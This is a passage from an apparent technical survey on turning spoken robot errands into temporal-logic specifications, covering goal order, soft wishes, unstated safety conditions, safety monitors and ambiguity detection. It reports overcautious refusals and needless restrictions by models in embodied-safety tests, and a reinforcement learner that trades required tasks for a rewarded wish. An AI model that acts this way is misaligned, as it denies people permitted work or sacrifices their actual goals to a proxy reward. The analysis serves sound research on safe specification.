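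That argument for imposing an order whenever there is doubt works only if the translator picks the right order. A speaker who needs cash to pay at the pharmacy wants to visit the bank first, even though the command mentions it second. Following the order of mention would then guarantee failure, while the unordered formula would leave some chance of success.

A little algebra shows when imposing the order of mention pays. Let q₁ be the probability that the speaker needs that order and q₂ the probability that they need the reverse. Let B be the cost of a failed errand and D the average cost of the extra travel. If the planner's preferred route is equally likely to go either way, leaving the order open costs (q₁ + q₂)B/2 on average, and imposing the order of mention costs D + q₂B. Imposing it is cheaper when

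D < (q₁ − q₂)B/2.

If a failed errand wastes an hour and the detour adds three minutes on average, q₁ must exceed q₂ by more than 0.1. These probabilities cannot be estimated from the test sets above, which do not record whether the speaker would have accepted another order. They can also vary greatly with context.

### Which default to use

Order of mention is the easiest default to apply, and language models may tend to use it without being told to. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell if one step of a recipe must come before or after another. Half of its 2,840 questions, which cover 57 recipes, are about steps that depend on each other, and the other half are about steps that could be done in either order. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions about dependent steps correctly but only 19% of those about independent ones, so it usually reported a required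 order where there was none. When it also had to explain its answers, the figures were 86% and 57%.

Lal and colleagues suspect that the models treated the written order of the steps as evidence that later steps depend on earlier ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Relying on written order is fairly harmless in a recipe, because the writer has already put the steps in an order that works, but someone giving a robot an errand may not have done so.

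Another default is to impose an order only where one goal makes another possible. *PsALM* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that goes to a coffee machine, makes coffee and delivers it to an employee. The person giving the command doesn't need to specify that the coffee comes before the delivery, but whether the formula must include that order depends on the propositions. If one of them means "the employee has received coffee", and the planner's world model requires the robot to have coffee before delivering any, the unordered formula is enough. If the propositions record only where the robot is, the planner can send it to the employee without coffee and then to the machine. The errand's p and b record only the robot's location, so the formula must include any dependence between the two stops.

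Preconditions are a better guide than order of mention because they give the correct order even when the speaker mentions the goals in reverse. But a translator can use only the preconditions available to it. It can infer that coffee must be made before anyone drinks it, but not that a particular customer has no cash.

For plain lists of places, the unordered formula seems the best starting point. Menghi and colleagues used their patterns to express requirements from existing robot projects, and the plain visit pattern occurred 25 times, while the sequenced and ordered patterns occurred once each. This is weak support, because many of those requirements were rules for reacting to events rather than errands. When the command contains "then" or "first", or a known precondition links two goals, the ordered formula is usually the safest of the three stricter ones. It blocks the early bank visit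 that the sequenced formula allows, and it still accepts a pharmacy and a bank that share a building. It fails when the only route to the first goal runs through the second, in which case the translator can use the sequenced formula instead.

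## Which parts of a command are obligations and which are only wishes?

Settling the order of the pharmacy and the bank still leaves the café. The speaker asked for a stop there "if you can", and a translator could treat those words in four ways:

| Reading | Café open, two-minute detour | Café open, one-hour detour | Café closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | stop | stop | the errand fails |
| Required when feasible | stop | stop | skip it |
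| Desired | stop | probably skip it | skip it |
| Merely permitted | stop or skip it | stop or skip it | skip it |

If a translator drops "if you can" from a command, the result is a plain requirement, which hardly any speaker would have meant. The phrase fits "required when feasible" and "desired" about equally well. "Preferably" suggests a desire and "you may" a permission, although polite speakers also use "you may" for requests. "Try to" asks for an attempt. A robot that drives to the café and finds the door locked has tried, while one that never went has not. The goal proposition c is false in both cases, so a formula that mentions only c cannot distinguish them.

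### Why a plain formula loses the wish

A wish is a preference among accepted traces, which an LTL formula cannot express because it only determines whether each trace is accepted. Adding the clause F c ∨ ¬F c, meaning that the robot either visits the café or does not, to F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k gives a logically equivalent formula, since the clause holds for every trace.

If the speaker only permitted the café stop, the errand formula already captures that meaning. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, calls an act optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The formula treats the stop as optional because it implies neither F c nor G ¬c.

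Permissions need more care when they limit a ban, as in "make no other stops, but you may stop at the café". In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, the two hardest of the fifteen requirements were both about permission. Six models translated these two correctly on 17% and 27% of attempts, compared with an average of 83% for the other thirteen requirements. One of the two allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula made the override available when neither condition held but did not prevent it when one did.

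"Required when feasible" raises a different problem, because it depends on what the robot could have done. Suppose the robot produces the trace {p}, {b}. It obeyed if the café was closed, but disobeyed if the café was open and within reach. No formula over p, b, c and k can distinguish these cases, because the trace is the same in both. Adding a proposition for "the café is open" helps only partly, since an open café in the middle of the park is still out of reach.

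The planner can determine feasibility before the robot leaves. It first looks for a plan that satisfies F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k ∧ F c, and drops F c only if none exists. A test on one trace cannot replace this search, because the search covers all possible trips.

### Formal ways to keep a wish

Gerevini and Long added wishes to PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006). The errand might look like this, with time in minutes:

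```
(:constraints (and
   (sometime (at pharmacy))
   (sometime (at bank))
   (always (not (at park)))
   (preference cafe (sometime (at cafe)))))
(:metric minimize
   (+ (total-time) (* 10 (is-violated cafe))))
```

Here "sometime" corresponds to F and "always" to G. A preference always counts as true when the planner checks whether a plan is valid, so a closed café cannot make the errand fail. It affects only the metric, where "is-violated" equals 1 if the plan misses the café and 0 otherwise. The robot will therefore accept a detour of up to ten minutes to reach the café.

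The way wishes are grouped also affects how many violations are counted. Gerevini and Long compare a single preference that every tourist visit Paris with a separate preference for each tourist. Both versions are violated once if one tourist stays away, but if five stay away, the single preference is still violated only once, while the separate preferences give five violations. "Stop at the café and the bakery if you can" can be read in the same two ways, and only separate preferences give the robot a reason to visit the café when the bakery is shut.

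PDDL3 is one case of a more general method, weighted soft constraints. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write it as

minimise f₀(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(x), subject to every hard constraint,

where x is the plan, f₀ its ordinary cost, vᵢ(x) the degree to which the plan violates wish i, and wᵢ the weight of that wish. PDDL3 records only whether a plan violates a wish. With STL, vᵢ could also reflect how far the robot fell short.

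Minimum-violation planning grew out of rules that conflict with one another. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) takes an ordered list of LTL formulas and seeks a plan that keeps the most important ones while breaking less important ones, perhaps only for a while. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) measures a violation by the moments one would have to delete from the trace to repair it. For a trace w and a rule with automaton A and priority ϖ(A), the "level of unsafety" is

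λ(w, A) = min ϖ(A)·|I|,

where I ranges over the sets of moments whose deletion leaves a trace that A accepts. If "try to avoid the park" has priority 5, the trace { }, {k}, {k}, {p}, {b} scores 10, and a quicker crossing with only one moment in the park scores 5. The measure suits soft prohibitions but not the café, because deleting moments cannot add a visit. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same approach for LTL on finite traces, with a penalty for breaking each rule.

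A ranked, or lexicographic, objective compares plans the way a dictionary orders words. In the notation of Goel and colleagues, it is

lex min (V₁(x), …, V_K(x), f₀(x)), subject to every hard constraint,

where V₁ adds up the violations of the most important wishes, V₂ those of the next group, and so on. A later entry matters only when all earlier entries tie. Son and Pontelli had defined such an order for plans in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*. As the survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) restates it, plan α beats plan β if for some i the two tie on wishes 1 to i − 1 and α does better on wish i. A most preferred plan is one that no other plan beats.

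*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) scores a ranked list of LTL goals differently, by how far down the list the system gets before a goal fails. If visiting the café comes third and posting a letter fourth, a robot that finds the café closed does not improve its score by posting the letter, though it would under the lexicographic definition.

These objectives can distinguish the readings of "if you can" when the map is known. Ranking the café stop above travel time gives "required when feasible", since no amount of time saved can justify skipping it. Weighing the stop against travel time gives "desired". Ranking it below travel time produces a stop only when it adds no travel time, which is close to mere permission.

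In a scheduling problem from Goel and colleagues, the schedule depends on how the solver prioritises competing wishes. Alice works eight-hour shifts, must work at least 16 hours and has Wednesday off. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work Thursday, while her manager wants to minimise her hours. If her strong preferences have a weight of 3 and her slight preference a weight of 1, the solver gives her only Monday and Tuesday, because a Thursday shift adds eight hours and avoids only one penalty point. If her wishes rank above minimising hours, she works all three days.

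### When a wish outbids an obligation

Planners can keep hard constraints separate from the objective, but a reinforcement learner usually receives a single reward for everything. Suppose it earns 10 for completing the required errands and 3 for stopping at the café. If it skips the café, it completes the errands with probability 0.95. If it includes the café, the longer trip lowers that probability to 0.7, because the battery may run out or the bank may close. Assume that it always reaches the café when it tries. The expected rewards are:

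- without the café: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- with the café: 0.7 × 10 + 3 = 10

The learner chooses the café, which raises the chance of failing the errands from 5% to 30%. This choice maximises its reward, but the reward does not capture what "if you can" means.

More generally, let R be the reward for the errands, r the reward for the café, and p₀ and p₁ the probabilities of completing the errands without and with the café. The learner includes the café when

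r > R(p₀ − p₁).

Here the threshold is 2.5, so cutting the café reward to 2 would solve the problem on this map. On a map where the detour lowered the probability of success by only 0.1, the threshold would be 1 and the learner would take the detour again. The ratio r/R is the largest drop in that probability that the learner will accept to fulfil the wish. With rewards of 3 and 10 the ratio is 0.3, and few people who say "if you can" would agree to a drop that large.

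Giving the café reward only when the errands also succeed would help. Including the café would then be worth 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, so the learner would skip it. But a café reward of 4 would raise that value to 9.8, and the learner would include the café.

A ranked objective stops the learner from trading an obligation for a wish. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected second reward among all policies that maximise the expected first reward. The learner skips the café, however large the reward for visiting it, because skipping it gives an expected first reward of 0.95 rather than 0.7.

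Strict ranking would also skip the café if stopping there lowered the probability of completing the errands from 0.95 to 0.949. Almost every detour adds some risk, so the learner might never stop there, and the wish would again have no effect. One compromise is to set a threshold, such as 0.94, and treat every policy that completes the errands with at least that probability as equally good. The learner then chooses the one most likely to stop at the café.

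Learning with lexicographic objectives is harder than learning with a single reward. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman equation, on which standard methods rely, does not apply to earlier approaches to lexicographic tasks. They describe these approaches as heuristics without guarantees, some of which may not reach the goal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that its algorithms converge, however, so the criticism may not apply to every method.

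Weights can reproduce a ranking if violations are measured in a limited number of levels. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for cars, where keeping to the lane may conflict with passing a broken-down vehicle. It divides violations into discrete levels and uses bit-shifting to pack them into one number. With 16 levels per rule, for example, the number could be 16v₁ + v₂, where v₁ is the violation level of the more important rule and v₂ that of the other. Lowering v₁ by one level reduces the number by 16, which outweighs any increase in v₂ because v₂ can rise by at most 15. An ordinary solver can therefore apply the ranking by minimising this number.

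### Which words mark a wish?

Engineers avoid much of the doubt about what is obligatory by giving a few words fixed meanings, but people talking to a robot follow no such convention. According to *ReqSeek* (2026), the requirements standard ISO 29148 uses "shall" for an obligation, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission.

Goel and colleagues sorted common cues into three levels to build test problems from everyday travel requests. "Must", "need" and "avoid" mark hard constraints, "should" and "plan to" mark strong preferences, and "would like", "hope" and "ideally" mark weak ones. Expressions not on the list, such as "if you can" and "try to", count as weak preferences until someone reviews them.

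Under these rules, "while avoiding the park" is a hard constraint, which seems right. But when a clause contains several cues, the strictest one normally applies, so "ideally, avoid the park" would also become a hard constraint. Classifying such clauses correctly requires working out which part of the sentence a hedge modifies, and a list of words is not enough for that.

The uncertain scope of the park ban also affects what the robot is obliged to do. If the ban covers only the café stop, it is part of the wish, and a robot that skips the café is allowed to drive through the park.

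### Do language models keep the hedge?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often translators into LTL or STL preserve "if you can". The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, whose system translates requests into optimisation problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash writes a structured list of hard and soft constraints, which ordinary code converts into a solver program. In 180 travel requests, the model turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints (14%) and 5 of 116 requirements into soft ones (4%).

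Eleven of the 17 hardened preferences did no harm. Hardening a preference often makes no difference when the plan can satisfy it anyway. For example, requiring the café matters little on a day when it is open and nearby. None of the five softened requirements caused a failure.

These rates may be lower than a robot's translator would achieve, because the prompt included a warning that some constraints might be soft and an instruction to judge their strength. A prompt for a single LTL formula gives the model no way to express a preference.

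Labelling wishes explicitly seems to help. The system solved 98.8% of 85 problems that introduced wishes as "preferred but not required", compared with 85.0% of the travel requests, which used words such as "must" and "would like" to show how strict a condition was. The two sets differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Weights are harder to recover from words. In 15 nurse-scheduling problems, phrases such as "slightly prefers" and "strongly prefers" stood for numerical weights. A model that had to choose its own weights while writing a solver program reached the best schedule in 9 problems, compared with 14 when the program received the true weights.

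Additive weights also caused five of the system's six errors on a separate set of 75 problems with ranked wishes. In those five, the system had added the wishes and the cost together, so the solver dropped wishes when that saved money.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how models interpret words that can signal obligation. GPT-4o judged that 2% of a set of everyday sentences expressed an obligation. After the researchers added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to", the figure was 98%. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the altered sentences 3.33 for obligation on average, and GPT-4o rated them 4.90. Across the models tested, they judged "should" to express an obligation 79% of the time, close to the 86% for "must".

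A translator with this habit would turn recommendations into hard constraints. But the models are from 2025 or earlier, and they were classifying sentences rather than writing specifications. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model formalizing legal rules turned permission to close a complaint, given the consumer's consent, into an obligation to close it. The error occurred with an early prompt and did not recur with later ones.

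Rewriting instructions with standard terms such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY is not enough by itself. *One Step at a Time* (2026) rewrote procedures for software agents using these terms, and the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 61% to 83% across 12 domains. But in early trials, inserting the keywords alone made almost no difference. The version that raised the success rate also specified which tool to use at each step, the thresholds for decisions and what to do in unusual cases.

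### Letting the speaker mark the wishes

A system can also have users label each constraint as hard or soft, as the planning assistant in *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. The assistant translates the hard constraints into LTL and checks plans against them, and it uses a language model to rate how well each plan meets the soft ones. An earlier version had a strictness slider, but users found it difficult to choose a value or predict its effect.

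Twelve people tried the assistant with both hard and soft constraints, with each kind alone, and with neither. They found it significantly more useful with both kinds than with hard constraints alone, but not significantly more so than with soft constraints alone. With so few participants, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

Five of the twelve users changed a soft constraint to a hard one after seeing plans that did not satisfy it. Users may therefore mark a constraint as hard because they have lost patience with the planner, even if the task could succeed without it. If such a user marked the café visit in the errand as hard, a closed café would keep the robot from going to the pharmacy.

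A reasonable default for "if you can" is to keep the pharmacy, the bank and the park ban as hard constraints and rank the café next, with a limit on the extra time and risk it can add. The speaker has not given that limit, so the translator needs to use a default value or ask the speaker.

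## Which safety conditions does a command leave unsaid?

Some safety conditions never make it into the command. People who send a robot to the pharmacy don't add "and don't block the fire exit" or "don't spill the coffee you're carrying". Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, explain that people easily forget such conditions because the world already satisfies them. The exit is clear and the coffee is in its cup when the speaker gives the command, so neither comes to mind.

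A formula that omits a condition permits every violation of it. Let x mean that the robot is blocking an exit. The errand formula F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k does not contain x, so adding x to any moment of an accepted trace gives another accepted trace. For example, the formula accepts { }, {p}, {b}, and it also accepts { }, {p, x}, {b, x}. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the same problem for a robot that has to move a box, where an objective that covers only the box implies indifference to a nearby vase. This indifference can cause harm because a planner searches for the quickest route, so the robot will stop in front of the fire exit if that is the nearest place to stop.

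### Adding the same safety formulas to every task

The simplest remedy is to write the safety formulas once and join them to each task:

φ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ

Here φ is the task formula, and each ψ is a standing safety formula such as G ¬x. This works only if the robot can detect when x is true.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind. An expert writes the safety constraints in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and the expert checks the result. Software converts the combined formula into an automaton and uses it to check each action proposed by a planner based on GPT-4. It rejects any action that would violate the formula and sends the planner an explanation.

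In simulated homes with one to five constraints per task, the planner never violated the expert-checked formulas and completed 98% of the tasks. Without the expert's check, 84% of runs were safe in a set of navigation tasks and 94% in a set that also involved handling objects. When GPT-4 received the constraints only as English text, 54% to 62% of runs were safe.

A safety formula can require an action, although *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) objects that monitors of this kind stop the task, whereas many household hazards call for an extra action. If o means that the stove is on, G(o → F ¬o) requires the robot to leave the stove off at the end of a finite trace. Yang and colleagues' monitor enforces such requirements by not letting the planner finish early. In one example, the planner put a book on a shelf and tried to stop, and the monitor made it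 carry out two more errands that the constraints required.

A more serious limitation is that someone has to list every safety condition in advance, as *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) points out. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) shortens the list with a system called RoboGuard. Its designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a language model turns them into LTL formulas about the places and objects on the robot's current map. The researchers prove that the robot's final plan always satisfies these formulas, but the proof does not show that the model interpreted the rules correctly.

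### Checking the task formula against the safety rules

Another approach is to check whether the task formula already respects a safety formula. The language of a formula, written L(φ), is the set of traces it accepts. The task formula φ complies with the safety formula ψ if

L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ),

which means that ψ accepts every trace that φ accepts. Software can test this language inclusion by converting both formulas into automata and searching for a trace that φ accepts and ψ rejects. If φ is F p ∧ F b and ψ is G ¬k, the trace {k}, {p}, {b} is a counterexample. It shows that the task formula permits driving through the park, and adding G ¬k repairs it.

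A translator that checks inclusion also needs to check that the formula accepts at least one trace. The formula F k ∧ G ¬k contradicts itself and accepts no traces, so no counterexample exists and it passes every inclusion check.

Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, automated both the check and the repair:

1. GPT-4 translates a driving instruction into LTL.
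2. The model matches the proposition names to those in the safety rule.
3. An inclusion checker searches for a counterexample.
4. If it finds one, the model explains what went wrong and rewrites the formula, which then goes back through the checks.

The researchers tried this on 50 instructions with a single safety rule. A formula violated the rule if it accepted at least one trace that the rule rejected. Only one of the initial formulas complied. None of the final formulas violated the rule, because the system outputs only formulas that pass the check. It produced an output for 36 instructions. For the other 14, either the software failed or the system found no compliant formula within 25 rounds, in some cases because none existed.

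The result also does not extend to hazards that the rule omits, and the rule is a poor description of safe driving. As printed, it requires a car that never turns right to be at its destination at every moment, including the start.

A repair can also change the task. Li and colleagues found that 88% of the final formulas matched the original instructions. In their main example, the driver must first go straight for 200 metres. The repaired formula requires the car either to do this at some point or never to do it, F a ∨ G ¬a. Every trace satisfies this condition, so the first leg becomes optional. The same repair to the errand would replace F b with F b ∨ G ¬b, and the robot could skip the bank.

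### Working out the conditions from the surroundings

A robot can also look for safety conditions when it arrives. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that gives camera images to a vision-language model. The model might infer from a wet-floor sign that the robot should avoid the area around the sign, or from a line of cones that the robot shouldn't pass between them. Other software marks these areas on a map and adjusts the robot's movements to avoid them.

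In 30 simulated runs that directed the robot towards a hazard, CORE kept it safe 93.3% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a version that wrote its rules before seeing the surroundings. CORE also succeeded in 96.6% of the runs where the planned route was already safe. With a real robot, its success rate was 86.6% for both kinds of run, and in one run an overcautious rule blocked a safe route. CORE's rules only cover where the robot may go, so they could keep a fire exit clear but not prevent a spill.

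Shah and colleagues instead infer what people want from how they have left a place. Their algorithm looks for preferences that would make the current arrangement a likely result of people's past actions. For example, if boxes fill a storeroom except for a strip in front of the door, someone probably wants the door clear. They tested this only in small demonstration environments. In a real storeroom, the strip might be empty only because there were no more boxes.

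### Do language models notice unstated hazards?

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a household simulator with 161 scenarios and 388 safety risks. In one scenario, the agent has to put an apple on a plate but can't see that the plate is dirty until it opens the cabinet. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely, even though the prompt included a general reminder about hazards. It met 61.5% of the safety conditions that its actions triggered. Listing the conditions in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, so much of the difficulty lay in noticing them. Asking GPT-4o to identify the risks itself before planning left the safe completion rate at 33.8% and cut the overall completion rate to 53.8%.

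A model that recognises a hazard can still produce an unsafe plan. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave models complete written descriptions of homes, so they did not have to interpret images. The 243 tasks had about 12 potential hazards each, such as a metal spoon in the microwave. Qwen3-32B correctly judged whether a single action was safe 92.6% of the time, but at most 31.3% of its plans were both safe and successful. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share rose from 35.8% with ordinary examples to 78.2% with examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to review its plan. The guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, so the higher figure does not show how well the model would notice hazards unaided.

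*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a safe and a dangerous instruction for the same image. For example, lighting a candle on a coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. On average, 13 models recognised 30.1% of the dangerous instructions and approved 88.1% of the safe ones. They judged both instructions correctly in only 24.1% of the 1,512 pairs.

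The newest test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite tendency. It used computer-generated images to set 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. Several tasks could share an image, each with a different instruction. The models had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or adding safety constraints, then identify the risk and propose a suitable next step. The researchers withheld user preferences that might have revealed the right precaution.

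Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, getting everything right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequence tasks. In the single-image tasks, it went ahead in only 4.6% of cases that called for a different response, but it held back or added restrictions in 49.2% of cases where it could safely have gone ahead. The overall scores are somewhat generous because a response that adds constraints has to include only half of those in the reference answer.

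The wording of a test and the responses it offers probably affect how cautious a model appears. Newer models may also be more cautious, but that does not fully explain the difference between the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was overcautious in 75.4% of the harmless single-image tasks in EmbodiSafety.

None of these experiments tested translators that produce temporal logic. A translator that receives only the command is even less likely to detect a hazard. When Cui and colleagues removed the images, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the single-image tasks fell from 50.3% to 32.3% with the instructions alone.

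### When a safety condition makes the errand impossible

Suppose the only road to the bank crosses the park. The speaker meant "while avoiding the park" to apply only to the café stop, and would let the robot drive through the park to the bank. But the robot has a standing rule never to enter the park, G ¬k. The combined formula F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k accepts the trace {p}, {b}, so it is not contradictory, and it passes an inclusion check against the rule. Only the planner, which has the map, can detect that the robot cannot reach the bank without entering the park.

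A robot could refuse a command that conflicts with its safety constraints. Yang and colleagues ran three tests with such a conflict, and their system stopped each time without entering an unsafe state. Planners that received the constraints only as text tried to complete the task anyway and violated them. Refusal makes sense when the rule protects people from serious harm, but less sense when the rule is only the system's guess about what the speaker wants, because the guess then overrides the command.

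RoboGuard also gives safety priority. If the proposed plan violates the safety formula, the published algorithm discards the plan and keeps only the formula. In this example, the formula is G ¬k, which a robot can satisfy by staying at home. A more helpful system would offer to go to the pharmacy and skip the bank.

Relaxing the rule could let the robot complete the whole errand. If r means that the robot is on the park road, replacing G ¬k with G(k → r) lets it cross the park as long as it stays on the road. This may be enough if the rule was meant to protect the grass, but if it was meant to keep robots away from children, the road may be no better than the rest of the park. The system cannot determine the rule's purpose from the formula.

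Who may relax a condition should depend on where it came from and whom it protects:

| Condition | Who may relax it |
|---|---|
| The speaker's own request to avoid the park | the speaker |
| The system's guess that the speaker dislikes muddy wheels | the speaker |
| The operator's rule against entering the park | the operator |
| Cones that close a path to the public | whoever manages the park |

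In RoboGuard, the designer sets the rules before the robot starts work, and the language model that interprets them never receives the user's commands. This prevents a user from talking the robot out of a rule that protects other people. But the designer may not have foreseen a problem such as a bank that the robot can reach only through the park, and may not be available when the problem arises.

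A system can't ask about every unstated condition, but when it finds a conflict, it can ask one specific question: "The only road to the bank goes through the park. May I use it, or should I skip the bank?" If the speaker set the ban or the system guessed it, the speaker can answer. If the operator set it, the robot should ask the operator and can visit the pharmacy while it waits.

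## Does disagreement among sampled formulas reveal an ambiguous command?

When a command conflicts with a safety rule, a robot has an obvious reason to question its user. Most ambiguous commands cause no such conflict, so a translator needs another way to detect them. One popular method uses the partly random way language models choose words. The translator gives the model the same command several times, groups the resulting formulas by meaning, and measures how widely they spread. If they fall into several groups, the command may have several readings.

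### When do two formulas mean the same thing?

Comparing the formulas as text would not work. F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k and ¬F k ∧ F b ∧ F p look different but accept exactly the same traces. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent when the formula

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

has no satisfying trace. The left half describes a trace that φ accepts and ψ rejects, and the right half describes the reverse.

Software turns this combined formula into an automaton and searches it for an accepting path. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. If there is one, it gives a distinguishing trace, usually called a witness.

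The search tracks progress on the unordered formula F p ∧ F b and the sequenced formula F(p ∧ F b) together. After {b}, the unordered formula still requires a pharmacy moment, while the sequenced one requires a pharmacy moment and another bank moment, either at the same time or later. After {b}, {p}, the unordered formula holds and the sequenced one does not, so {b}, {p} is a witness. No shorter trace is a witness, because {p, b} satisfies both formulas and every other single moment satisfies neither.

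The automaton can grow exponentially, so the check can be very slow in the worst case. As an example of ordinary sizes, *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that drone commands with up to five constraints produced automata with an average of 354 states and about 21,000 transitions. The SELP system checks equivalence with the software library Spot. The number of checks is also manageable, because a formula equivalent to one member of a group is equivalent to all of them. Each new formula therefore needs comparing with only one member of each group. Sorting 200 formulas into three groups takes fewer than 600 checks, whereas comparing every pair would take 19,900.

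STL formulas are harder to compare because they contain time bounds and numerical thresholds. Wang et al. and Fushimi et al. both rewrite the formulas into a standard form before comparing them. If the rewriting rules miss an equivalence, formulas with the same meaning end up in separate groups, and the disagreement looks larger than it is.

Some formulas differ only on traces that cannot occur in practice. Suppose the robot cannot be at the pharmacy and the bank at the same moment, which gives the constraint C = G ¬(p ∧ b). The ordered formula φ = (¬b U p) ∧ F b and the "strictly later" formula ψ = ¬b U (p ∧ ¬b ∧ X F b) are equivalent under C, because the robot is not at the bank when it first reaches the pharmacy, so the bank visit that φ requires must come later. Software confirms this by checking that no trace satisfies C ∧ φ ∧ ¬ψ or C ∧ ¬φ ∧ ψ.

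VERIMED, the system that *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* applied to the dialysis machine, adds background facts of this kind, such as that a flow rate cannot be negative, to every comparison. It also gives the model a fixed list of 85 variables. Otherwise the model might call a proposition "at_bank" in one attempt and "bank_visited" in another, and the software would count them as different. A false background fact can make the software treat different formulas as equivalent. For example, if the bank has a counter inside the pharmacy, C hides a difference that can arise when the robot runs.

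### Measuring the spread

Suppose a translator samples ten formulas for the errand and sorts them into three groups:

| Samples | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k | either order, never in the park |
| 3 | (¬b U p) ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k | pharmacy first, never in the park |
| 1 | F p ∧ F b ∧ F ¬k | either order, outside the park at some moment |

Wang and colleagues define disagreement as one minus the share of the largest group, which here is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Entropy takes all the groups into account. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i,

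H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits.

Entropy is zero when all the samples agree. Ten samples split 6 and 4 have the same disagreement, 0.4, as ten split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but the first split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the second 1.77. Entropy therefore distinguishes a command with one serious rival reading from one for which the model produces many different formulas.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed the same measure for ordinary text in 2023 and called it semantic entropy. Grouping text answers requires judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, whereas for LTL the grouping is exact. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) explains that grouping is needed because entropy computed over raw strings rises whenever the wording varies. It also argues that semantic entropy confuses diversity with uncertainty, since a model may give several different answers that are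 all valid. In the errand example, a speaker who doesn't care about the order would be happy with a plan from either of the first two groups.

The third group in the table is a translation error in which the model wrote F instead of G. Without that sample, disagreement would fall to 0.33 and entropy to 0.92 bits. So part of the spread comes from the command and part from the model's mistakes, and we can't tell from either number how much comes from each.

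Small samples also miss readings. If a model produces a reading 10% of the time, ten samples miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This is why McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual estimate of semantic entropy is too low when there are few samples.

### Voting for the largest group

The same grouping can also be used to choose a formula. Wu and colleagues' system, SELP, has a language model explain and paraphrase each command 20 times. A second model, trained on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas, then writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. SELP groups the 200 formulas by equivalence and keeps one from the largest group. This raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for moving blocks. On two older sets of commands written by crowd workers,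 accuracy rose from 92.7% to 96.6% and from 91.0% to 96.0%.

Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting makes a model highly reliable if it is right more than half the time. That would follow if its mistakes were independent. But with independent mistakes, a translator that was right 88.4% of the time would almost never get a majority vote over 200 samples wrong, and SELP still got 2% of the drone commands wrong. For those commands, the largest group of sampled formulas must have shared a mistake.

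Voting also discards the disagreement that could reveal an ambiguous command. For the errand above, SELP would return the unordered formula and discard the three votes for visiting the pharmacy first. This does no harm on SELP's own test sets, where every command has one intended answer because Wu and colleagues generated each formula first and then wrote a command to match it, but a user's command may not have a single intended answer.

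### Where can the candidates come from?

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to get candidate formulas, but how often a formula appears depends on the model's biases, not on how often speakers mean it. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models produce more than one logical reading. It used templates for five kinds of ambiguity, with sentences such as "the man saw the boy with the telescope" and "every cow saw a dog". Each sentence had two correct formulas in first-order logic. The prompt contained the building blocks for both formulas but no example of the ambiguity.

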